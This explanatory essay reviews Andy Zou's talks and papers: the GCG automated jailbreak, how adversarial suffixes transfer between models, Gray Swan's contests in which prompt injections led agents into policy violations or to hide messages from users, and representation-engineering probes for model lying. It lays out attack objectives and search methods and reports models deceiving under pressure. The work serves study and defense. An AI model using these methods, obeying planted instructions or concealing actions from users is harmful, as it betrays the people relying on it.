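# Andy Zou's talks on universal jailbreaks, representation engineering and circuit breakers

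## The talks and the ideas they assume

Andy Zou is a PhD student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how language models fail under attack and how to make them harder to misuse. Zou names Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson on his homepage as his advisers there, and Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt as his earlier advisers at UC Berkeley. Kolter and Fredrikson co-authored all three papers behind his talks, which cover an automated attack on chatbots (2023), reading and steering a model's internal states (2023), and a defense called circuit breakers (2024). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, co-authored the second and third.

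Zou also has a commercial interest in the subject. MERL's *Andy Zou presents talk titled Red Teaming AI Agents in-the-wild* (2025), a notice from a Mitsubishi Electric research laboratory, lists him as chief technology officer and cofounder of Gray Swan AI, which sells AI security, and as a cofounder of the Center for AI Safety. He may no longer be chief technology officer, because in December 2026 the leadership list in Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* had four names, including Kolter and Fredrikson but not Zou. Writing for the company, Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, announced a $40 million funding round and more than 20 customers, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the users of its platform. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee. Much of the evidence in Zou's later talks comes from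 contests that Gray Swan ran. The company stood to gain both from his reports that every agent broke and from his reports that its own models lasted longest, so tests by outsiders matter more than usual.

### From attack to defense to agents

The 2023 talks were about attacks on language models. *Universal Jailbreaks with Zico Kolter, Andy Zou, and Asher Trockman*, a September episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, covers how the automated attack works, why it also works on commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude, and how one might defend against it. *Universal Jailbreaks* (Zou, 2023) was an invited talk at a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

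By October 2024 Zou had turned to the internals of models. In *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, a talk at a workshop run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Zou (2024) began with a complaint he credited to the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, that attacks on systems nobody uses don't matter much. Zou thought the same was true of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers had learned interesting things about small models in constrained settings, but with little effect on how anyone monitors or controls large ones. He proposed to study whole patterns of internal activity instead of single neurons, and to build a defense on what he found. In December 2024 he spoke at the NeurIPS workshop *Red Teaming GenAI*, which Cherepanova, Li and colleagues organized. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The workshop schedule doesn't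 list a topic for his talk.

In 2025 Zou's talks turned to agents, which are language models that take actions through tools such as email or a web browser. He gave "Red Teaming AI Agents in-the-wild" twice in March, first in a seminar series at UMass Amherst (2025) and then at MERL. According to the MERL abstract, the talk would cover vulnerabilities that "challenge assumptions about safe deployment" and some practical safeguards. In December he returned to FAR.AI and presented the results of a large contest in attacking agents in a short talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025). He did not mention circuit breakers, which had been central to the defense he offered a year earlier. He ended by describing the "incredible progress" of some recent models.

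The subject changed after companies began deploying different kinds of AI applications. Fredrikson told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that most AI applications were chatbots when Gray Swan opened its public contest platform, the Arena, in September 2024. By October 2026 its largest competition, with $300,000 in prizes, was entirely about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or forum post for an agent to read.

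Zou appears to have given no recorded public talk in 2026. His cofounders did speak that year. For instance, Kolter and Fredrikson were interviewed in June on the Latent Space podcast, in *Red-Teaming after Mythos*. A few of Zou's earlier talks are undated, including one in Pittsburgh for apricity's *ML Speaker Series*.

| Date | Venue | Title | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Cognitive Revolution podcast | Universal Jailbreaks (with Kolter and Trockman) | The automated attack | Recording, list of chapters |
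| December 2023 | SoLaR workshop, NeurIPS | Universal Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, going by the title | Video, no abstract |
| 25 October 2024 | FAR.AI Alignment Workshop | Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability | Internal states, honesty, circuit breakers | Full transcript |
| 15 December 2024 | Red Teaming GenAI workshop, NeurIPS | None ("Andy Zou and Q&A") | Not stated | Video |
| 10 March 2025 | UMass Amherst seminar | Red Teaming AI Agents in-the-wild | Agents | Schedule entry |
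| 26 March 2025 | MERL seminar | Same title | Agents | Abstract |
| October 2025 | Stanford, course CS329T | Course lecture | Adversarial attacks, including those on image classifiers | Slides |
| 1 December 2025 | FAR.AI | Current State of AI Agent Security | Agents, prompt injection | Full transcript |
| Undated | University of Toronto, Cohere, BuzzRobot | None given | The 2023 attack paper | Entries on his homepage |
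| Undated | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Oracle, Caltech, MIT-IBM, AISHED, PMAG | None given | Representation engineering | Entries on his homepage |
| Undated, before mid-2025 | apricity, Pittsburgh | ML Speaker Series | Not stated | Invitation |

### Tokens, activations and refusals

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and they depend on the text. The weights, which determine how each layer computes, are set during training and don't change between prompts. The model's final output is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

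So the probability of a whole answer y, given a prompt x, is a product with one factor per token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each factor depends on the tokens already written, so an answer that opens by agreeing will probably go on to help, rather than decline as it probably would if it had opened with an apology.

A model trained only on web text will continue almost anything, including a request for instructions to build a bomb. Developers therefore add refusal training, which is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Zou mentions two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences, then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second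 model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of better and worse answers. Developers can also add known attacks to the training examples, which is called adversarial training.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. People wrote early jailbreaks by hand. In *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?*, Zou and Hausenloy (2025) recall users who told ChatGPT to play an uncensored character or put a request inside a bedtime story. OpenAI patched many of these tricks, but new variants kept appearing.

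Zou explains this by describing the model as moving through a series of internal states while it writes. Refusal training adds a kind of early classification, where the model either refuses or carries on. The harmful states after that point remain unchanged and well connected to each other, so an attacker who gets past the first decision usually gets the whole answer. Training on known attacks blocks some ways past that decision but leaves others open. Xiangyu Qi of OpenAI, who spoke in the same UMass Amherst series two weeks after Zou, made a similar point in his title, "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Tokens Deep". Zou's description is a simplification, since no one has mapped these states, but it explains why he looked for a defense that acts at every step of the answer.

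### What an attacker can do, and how to count it

The difficulty of a jailbreak depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, like an ordinary ChatGPT user. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in any number inside the model would alter its output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it.

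Zou and Hausenloy think this difference determines what security is possible. A company that keeps its model behind an interface can filter what goes in and out, monitor the model's internal activity and ban abusive accounts. They argue that such defenses become essentially useless once the weights are public. They cite researchers who spent $200 to strip the safeguards from Llama-2, Meta's open-weight model, without damaging its general abilities.

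An attacker with white-box access can use the weights to search for a better input, or can change the weights themselves, as the people with the $200 did. In October 2024 Zou reported that circuit breakers greatly reduced harmful output under strong white-box attacks of the first kind. When asked in the same session about Cygnet, Gray Swan's most heavily defended line of models, he said it was probably not robust to fine-tuning, which changes the weights. The two statements are consistent, since a defense can withstand a search for better inputs and still fail completely once an attacker changes the weights.

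The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, and the trouble is that studies count different things as one attack. In December 2025 Zou reported a 100% success rate against agents, and also one policy violation for every 25 chats. The first figure counts targets, every one of which gave way at least once. The second counts conversations. If each chat had an independent 4% chance of success, 100 chats would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. Real attackers learn from their failures and some targets are harder than others, so the sum is only a rough guide, but it shows how a model can resist nearly every attempt and still fall to anyone patient. (His totals, 60,000 violations in more than 2 million chats, come out nearer one in 33.)

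Something similar happened with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters around its Claude model. Zou and Hausenloy recount that the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then opened a public demonstration, and after five days four participants had got through all eight levels.

The time it takes to break a model is another possible measure, but Gray Swan's founders give somewhat different accounts of it. Zou said in 2024 that in the company's first contest every model other than its own was broken "in the first hour or so". Fredrikson recalled to Kahn two years later that some open models from Chinese labs were broken within minutes, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours and were usually broken within about a day. Zou's account makes Gray Swan's product look better, while Fredrikson's is more favorable to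 companies that are now customers.

### Adversarial examples in images

Researchers who study jailbreaks took their methods, and much of their pessimism, from earlier work on image classifiers. A classifier takes the pixels of a picture and scores each possible label. Developers train it by adjusting its weights to reduce its error. An attacker can use the same procedure to increase the error by adjusting the pixels instead of the weights. For a picture x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that maximizes the error L(x + δ, y) without moving any pixel value by more than a small amount ε. The result is an adversarial example, a picture that looks the same to a person but gets a different label from the classifier. Zou and Hausenloy give the example of an orange that a model classifies as a banana after a change to a few pixels.

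In a well-known 2015 demonstration, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a classifier by changing each pixel value by less than one percent of its range. Such small changes can be enough because they add up across many inputs. Suppose one unit in the network sums its inputs, each multiplied by a weight wᵢ. An attacker who changes every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the total by ε · Σ|wᵢ|, which grows with the number of inputs, and a typical picture has about 150,000.

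Zou's Stanford slides from October 2025 show how much progress defenders had made. In 2024, the best standard accuracy on ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was 92.4%. The best robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack, was 59.6%.

That number means little without its threat model, the statement of what the attacker knows and may change. The 59.6% appears to match an entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, where the attacker has white-box access and may change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range, about 1.6%. With a larger allowance, or a different kind of change such as a sticker on the object, the figure would be lower or unknown. The two accuracies also seem to belong to different classifiers. The robust one gets roughly 79% on unaltered pictures, so of the 33 points between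 the slides' two numbers, about 13 come from making the classifier robust and about 19 from the attack. Either way, a decade of work on a small, clearly defined version of the problem had not solved it.

Zou treats jailbreaks as the same problem because the attacker's task has the same form. The model is fixed, the attacker controls the input, and a gradient shows which changes to the input make the wanted output more likely. That output is a wrong label for a classifier, while for a chatbot it can be the opening words of a compliant answer. The probability of those words is the product of the first few factors in the formula above. The Cognitive Revolution episode has a chapter on the comparison with vision models, and Fredrikson, talking to Latent Space about early research in the field, named Goodfellow's work as a direct inspiration.

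Attacks on chatbots differ from attacks on image classifiers in ways that help both sides. The attacker is not bound by a limit ε on changes to the input and can make the text as long and strange as they like, which is why course slides from USC describe the attack surface as very large. But unlike a classifier, which has to label every picture correctly, a chatbot can decline when in doubt, and its developer can put further checks around it. The record on images is therefore good evidence that a single model trained on past attacks won't withstand new ones. It is weaker evidence about a closed system with several layers of defense, which Zou and Hausenloy expect can become "meaningfully secure", though never perfectly so.

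Carrying the method over to text was also difficult in practice. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a token slightly, only swap it for a different one, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which swap will help. The 2023 paper's method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches through these swaps automatically. Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* presents GCG as the first fully automated method of jailbreaking large language models.

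## Universal and transferable attacks, from chatbots to agents

The title of the 2023 paper on GCG describes its attacks as universal and transferable, two properties that are easy to confuse. An attack is universal if it works on many different requests, and transferable if an attacker can find it on one model and use it on another.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, demonstrated universality on a small version of Llama-2. They searched for a single adversarial suffix, a string added to the end of a request, that worked on 25 harmful requests. The suffix they found worked on 84 of 100 new ones. To demonstrate transfer, they found a suffix using small open models and added it to requests sent to GPT-3.5, whose weights they didn't have. It worked on 47% of those requests.

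The suffix that broke GPT-3.5 was also universal, since it was the same string each time. But a suffix can be universal on the model it came from and useless on others. Not all researchers use "universal" and "transferable" this way. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, call both properties transfer, which is "intra-model" when a suffix works on new requests and "inter-model" when it works on new models.

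### How GCG searches for a suffix

Zou and colleagues look for a suffix that makes the model open its answer with a phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. They target only this opening because the rest of the answer usually follows, and a suffix chosen to produce one particular set of instructions would fit only one request. The opening has to repeat the request because a suffix chosen to produce only "Sure" can succeed by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke instead. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) added that writing a fake agreement into the prompt works much less well than getting the model to generate one.

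Write xⱼ for a harmful request, yⱼ for the agreeable opening that goes with it, s for the suffix, and Pₘ for the probabilities that model m assigns. GCG looks for the s that maximizes

Σₘ Σⱼ log Pₘ(yⱼ | xⱼ, s)

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so every token of the opening adds a term. Summing over the requests j favors a universal suffix, and summing over the models m favors one that transfers. The formula doesn't include GPT-4 or Claude, so the attacker completes the search on open models and then, as Kolter described it, copies the result into ChatGPT.

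The search is hard because s consists of tokens. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token suffixes. An attacker with white-box access can instead smoothly adjust the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. Zou and colleagues found such attacks easy to construct, but the adjusted numbers usually match no real token, and a public chatbot accepts only text.

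GCG uses gradients more cautiously. At each position in the suffix, the gradient estimates how the objective would change if the attacker mixed in "a little bit of" each possible token, as Wang, Zou and colleagues put it in their talk slides, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*. Since a real swap replaces the whole token, GCG uses this estimate only to list promising swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the one that scores best, and repeats the process.

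Kolter called GCG about the simplest method that makes any use of gradients, and most of it was not new. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, differed mainly in choosing one position in advance, while GCG compares swaps at all positions. That change raised the success rate for making Llama-2 output an exact harmful string from 3% to 57%.

### What the attack achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues built AdvBench to test their attacks. It contains 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful requests. For the requests, an attack counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, even if the instructions it gave were poor.

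On Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safeguards, one suffix worked on 98% of new requests. To test transfer, the researchers optimized suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models, and tried them on 388 requests. The rates below are shares of those requests.

| Model | Request alone | Best single short suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
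| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column describes an attacker who keeps trying until something works. PaLM-2's rates also favor the attack, because the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any complied. The paper gives higher figures elsewhere for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%). The slides match the table, so "nearly half" is the safer summary for GPT-4.

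Claude 2 resisted the attacks best. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in the chat interface was partly responsible, and they still got harmful output from the model after some manual preparation.

These numbers are out of date. Angell, a researcher at New York University, said in a February 2026 talk that GCG suffixes don't work very well on most current models. He thought it was more common and more successful to have another model rewrite a request persuasively.

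### Why an attack on one model works on another

In 2023 the authors could only guess why the attack transferred. One possibility was distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's output, and researchers on image classifiers already knew that attacks transfer easily between a model and others trained to imitate it. Distillation would explain why GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable, but not why the attack worked on PaLM-2. Kolter thought the most likely cause was pretraining data. Companies train on much the same web text, which may contain patterns that mean nothing to people but help a model predict the next word. A string of apparent nonsense could then have a similar effect on every model that had learned those patterns.

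Zou and colleagues proposed testing the distillation account by building imitations of Claude or GPT-4 and checking whether attacks on them transfer better. Angell, Brinkmann and He ran a version of this test on open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. After this training, attacks developed on the imitator worked better on the original in all three pairs they tried. The imitator wasn't trained on any of the original's answers to harmful requests, so it couldn't have copied particular gaps in the original's refusals. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit how models represent text in general.

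They also compared 20 open models, using 10,329 attacks and ten answers to each. To measure how similar two models were, they checked whether both placed the same harmless prompts close together internally. An attack's strength on one model was always a good guide to its success on another when the two were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar. At Angell's 2026 talk, a listener objected that Llama before and after refusal training would have almost the same representations but completely different refusals. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible. I think the objection limits what the correlation can prove, but it matters less for the imitation experiment, because there the researchers changed the similarity themselves.

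*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that text jailbreaks made with GCG transferred between models that accept both text and images, while image jailbreaks barely transferred, even when optimized on eight models at once. The paper's proposed explanation is that all the models share text as an input, whereas an image acts more like a direct change to one model's internal numbers. Despite the apparent contradiction, this is compatible with the previous finding. Two models can agree about which prompts are alike and still encode them in different numbers, much as two maps of a city can use different grids. An attack written in one model's numbers is then meaningless to the other, but a text attack can transfer because each model encodes the text itself.

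Ball and colleagues, with Kolter among them, looked at what a successful suffix does inside a model. They computed a refusal direction v, the average activations on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. If a(x) stands for the activations on a request x, the "push" of a suffix s is

push = ⟨a(x), v⟩ − ⟨a(x + s), v⟩

The angle brackets denote how far the activations point along v, so a large push means the suffix has moved the model away from refusing. Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models and tried them on requests other than the ones they were generated for. With other factors held at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. How similar the original and new requests were in meaning made little difference.

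When the researchers changed GCG to favor suffixes with more push, its success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, which is some evidence of a small causal effect. Most of this work concerns transfer to new requests on the same model. Across models, suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on the weaker Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2, where successes were too rare to analyze.

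*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) offers a related explanation of universality based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The more universal a suffix is, the more it crowds out the request's influence just before the answer begins.

Researchers still disagree about how often attacks transfer between models. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GCG suffixes did not transfer reliably to models trained on human preferences. They failed to transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, and rarely transferred to GPT-4. By contrast, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a suffix found on one model with one request is already universal and transferable. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts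 as success. An attacker needs only one suffix that transfers, but transfer is reliable only if a typical run of the search produces one.

### Kolter's case for caring

Kolter opened his 2023 talk by getting GPT-3.5 to explain how to hotwire a car, and later asked whether anyone should care. He granted that the information was already online and that a chatbot giving out a probably useless tutorial was "just not that big a deal". He worried instead about models inside larger systems that read material from strangers.

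A language model receives both its instructions and its data as a sequence of tokens, so it may obey a command in a web page that it was only meant to summarize. Developers can mark off the data and tell the model to ignore instructions inside it, but an attacker can try to make the model treat the marked section as finished. Kolter compared this to running untrusted code. He also described an attack on Llama Guard, a Meta model that labels content as safe or unsafe. On the day Meta released it, his group found a string that made it label a request for bomb-making instructions as safe.

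The objection that the information is already online was a fair reason not to make much of GCG in 2023, but it has weakened as models have learned to do work as well as supply facts. Angell cited a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude, and malware that called Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code. The objection also doesn't address Kolter's main concern, since someone who hijacks an email agent wants it to act rather than provide information.

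Another objection is that a filter could catch strings of gibberish. Kolter replied that an attacker can target the filter too, though he conceded that this is much harder with black-box access. Cognitive Revolution lists a chapter on how making suffixes read more naturally makes them less effective. Kolter also thought that defending a chatbot probably didn't make economic sense, but that defending systems that handle untrusted data did. He suspected, but couldn't confirm, that OpenAI had added a moderation step to ChatGPT and then removed it because it got in the way of ordinary users.

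The most serious objection to GCG as a practical threat is that its attacks transfer unreliably. This objection is weaker against Kolter's forecast about agents, which doesn't depend on any particular way of finding attacks.

### The 2025 agent competition

Gray Swan ran a competition from March 8 to April 6, 2025, in which almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The agents were built on 22 models, whose names the competitors couldn't see, and worked in 44 simulated scenarios with explicit rules. One agent was a medical clerk that had to keep other patients' records private, and another sold insulin at a regulated price. Automated judges scored the attacks, and experts from the UK and US government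 institutes heard appeals.

Zou's account of the competition in December 2025 differs from the paper in several places.

| | Zou's talk | The paper |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 50 agents | 44 scenarios |
| AI labs | 10 | 8 named |
| Attempts | More than 2 million | 1.8 million |
| Violations | 60,000 | More than 62,000 |
| Success rate | One in 25 chats | 12.7% of sessions |
| Transfer between models | 15–50% | A rate for each pair of models |

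Most of these look like rounding or a different way of counting. The success rates are harder to reconcile. The paper's totals give one violation in 29 attempts, which doesn't match the talk's one in 25 either. The 12.7% is higher because it is a rate per session, and a session could presumably include several attempts.

The "100% success" in Zou's talk is the share of targets that were broken at least once. The 1.8 million attempts average about 1,860 for each combination of model and scenario, so even a success rate well under 1% would normally produce at least one violation in each. Zou's claim that the choice of base model didn't matter is true of the 100% figure, but the models differed considerably in how often they failed, and Claude models failed least often.

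Gray Swan later built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks, which gives a better measure of how easily agents break. When the researchers replayed these attacks against 19 models, a single try caused a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, the rate approached 100% for most models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had not been in the competition, so the attacks that broke them had transferred from other models.

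*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* supports much of Kolter's forecast. In the competition it describes, attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because contestants chose their own targets and methods. Filtering out gibberish would not have helped much, because people wrote these attacks, often disguising them as new instructions from the operator or as the model's own reasoning. The results support the warning about untrusted data, but they do not show that GCG itself was a danger to agents.

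Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to break.

### Hidden instructions in 2026

A second competition, held in late 2025, dealt only with indirect prompt injection and made the attacker's job harder. An attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent checking a user's email mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

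The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). Every model failed at least once, but Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, whereas in the earlier competition every model had failed in every scenario. This is evidence for the progress Zou mentioned at the end of his December talk, although the two competitions' percentages aren't directly comparable because their scenarios and rules differed.

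Transfer was very uneven. In the follow-up test, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. Ball and colleagues had seen the same asymmetry between small models. A model's resistance to attacks already in circulation is therefore good evidence of safety only if some of those attacks came from models at least as strong.

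Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, while real attackers usually have to guess. But the contest excluded attacks that adapt over several turns. Most models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool. The paper has co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were among those tested, though contestants saw only anonymous model names and software checked most of the harmful actions.

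Gray Swan has kept the contest going. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds through August 2026 and a new bug bounty for the software that companies use to run real agents. Researchers have also begun to look for such attacks outside contests. The program of a June 2026 conference from Stanford Security Lab (2026) includes two talks on prompt injections found in the wild, one of them a study of how common they are.

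Dziemian and colleagues doubt that training models to resist attacks will be enough, and recommend limiting what an agent can do after it has read untrusted material. They leave open whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, could catch an attack that doesn't show in the agent's reply.

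## Representation engineering and the claim that models have internal beliefs

Probes are part of representation engineering (RepE), a broader approach that Zou presented in October 2024. It involves reading high-level concepts, such as honesty, from a model's activations and then changing the activations to alter the model's behavior. Zou also used RepE to argue that language models have internal beliefs and sometimes lie about them. Later tests have cast doubt on this more ambitious claim.

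### Bottom-up and top-down

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study neurons and the circuits that connect them, and hope to build up to an explanation of the whole model. Zou prefers to start at the top, with activity across large populations of neurons. He took the contrast from cognitive neuroscience, where the Sherringtonian view explains the mind by connections between cells and the Hopfieldian view by patterns of activity across populations of cells.

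Zou's main analogy was the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where R is a constant. Anyone who knows the amount n, volume V and temperature T of a gas can calculate its pressure P without tracking individual particles. So a system can follow simple large-scale laws even when its parts behave in very complicated ways. The analogy doesn't show that neural networks have such laws, or that honesty would appear in them. Physicists know why the gas law holds and when it fails, for instance at high pressure, because they can derive it from the behavior of the particles. Nobody has a comparable derivation for a pattern in a model's activations, so it is hard to tell in advance where the pattern will stop working.

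*Mechanistic Interpretability*, another FAR.AI talk, gives evidence for the approach Zou criticizes. The speaker had trained a model only to predict well, and found by studying its weights that it had learned an algorithm based on trigonometry. Removing the parts used by the algorithm badly damaged performance, while removing everything else slightly improved it. This is a more exact confirmation than anything in Zou's talk. But the speaker claimed only that such understanding is possible "at least in some contexts", which doesn't answer Zou's complaint about scaling it up.

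In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, a talk from the same day as Zou's, Geiger (2024) distinguished between predicting, controlling and understanding models. RepE aims mostly at prediction and control, where the gas analogy also fits best. *Representation Engineering* (2023), the paper behind this part of Zou's talk, accepts that the field needs research from both directions.

### How the method works

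To find a direction for honesty, the researchers give the model the same true statement twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They record the activations after each token of the statement and subtract one set from the other. After doing this for many statements, they flip the sign of every second difference and use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most. They call this direction, v, the reading vector.

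*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides what follows into reading and control. To read new text with activations r, multiply the matching numbers in r and v and add up the products:

score = r · v

To steer the model, add some multiple α of the vector while the model is writing, or remove the concept by subtracting whatever part of r lies along v:

r′ = r + αv  or  r′ = r − (r · v / ‖v‖²) v

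Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the honest and dishonest instructions produce activations of (5, 3) and (2, −1) for one statement, and (1, 6) and (−2, 2) for another. Both differences are (3, 4), which scaled to length 1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). New text with activations (1, −2) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1, which counts as dishonest if the cutoff is zero. Adding 2v moves the activations to (2.2, −0.4) and raises the score to 1. The vector v separates activations under one instruction from activations under the other, but that doesn't guarantee that it stands for honesty.

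### When a false answer is a lie

Zou distinguished a truthful model, which avoids asserting falsehoods, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes to be true. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats it is honest but not truthful. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure.

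Zou's examples are harder to classify than he suggested. He asked a model what it would tell the police if it had killed someone and didn't want to get caught. It answered that it hadn't killed anyone and had been at home, and his detector flagged a lie. But the question was about an imaginary murderer, who probably would deny the killing, so the model may have answered sincerely even though the denial is a lie within the story. When Zou turned up the honesty direction, the model declined to tell the police anything, which he called technically not lying.

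Zou also asked the model who was president in 2030. It made up an answer, and he called this lying too. Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false, and a model that guesses a name may have no belief either way. In that case its answer isn't a lie, though it still falls short of honesty because the model asserts something it doesn't believe to be true. Steering did help here, because the model then answered that the president in 2030 was unknown.

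The detector seems to respond to something broader than lying. *Representation Engineering* reports that the detector flagged hallucinations and a passage where a student who had received a D− only considered claiming a better grade. The student had already admitted to the D− by then, but the model had given the letter D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%, so it had been almost as likely to lie about the grade as to admit it.

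### The argument for beliefs

Zou's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A direction in a model's activations predicts which answers are correct.
2. Readings along that direction change little when the prompt is misleading.
3. The model's outputs often disagree with the readings.
4. So the model has beliefs, and it sometimes lies about them.

This argument relies on a truthfulness direction, which the researchers fitted separately from the honesty vector, using prompts that ask the model to consider how truthful an answer is. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions and have one correct answer each. They compared three ways of choosing the model's answer: taking the one whose text the model gives the highest probability, which is the standard method; having the model rate each answer's truthfulness in words; and ignoring the output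 and scoring each answer along the direction. The table gives the percentage correct for Llama-2 chat models, with a range for three sets of fitting examples.

| Model size | Standard scoring | Rating in words | Reading the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

Readings also beat ordinary prompting with examples on five other question sets, by about 1 to 11 points on average. This is decent support for the first premise, although a small fraction of runs did much worse because the fitted direction reflected some superficial feature of the examples.

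The evidence for a supposed disagreement between output and belief is weaker. For the 70B model, the best reading beats standard scoring by 40 points, which Zou took as a sign that the model often knew the answer and gave another. But asking the model for a rating closes 29 of those points. Standard scoring measures which answer is more probable as text, so it can favor a misconception that people often repeat. If the same misconception gets a low rating when the model is asked about it, the two methods have measured different things, and it is a stretch to call the first result a lie.

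The evidence on misleading prompts is mixed. Zou told his audience that the internal measure "doesn't change that much". In the paper's test, the user suggested an answer before asking for the model's view. The default reading, taken at the last token of the prompt, fell from 53.9% to 37.9% on TruthfulQA for the 7B model and from 49.7% to 37.8% for the 13B model. Both drops were proportionally larger than the drops in the ratings the models gave in words. Readings at some of the tokens in the word "truthfulness" barely moved in these two models. So some internal signal resists suggestion, but a researcher has to know which tokens to read to find it.

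### What the direction might track instead

Even an accurate and stable direction might not track truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that researchers can only test a probe on settled facts, where the true claims are also the ones that are easy to verify online or that most Westerners believe. They propose four requirements for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate, stay coherent when a sentence is negated or rephrased, work the same way across subjects, and help determine the output. An earlier probe failed the coherence requirement, as its accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences.

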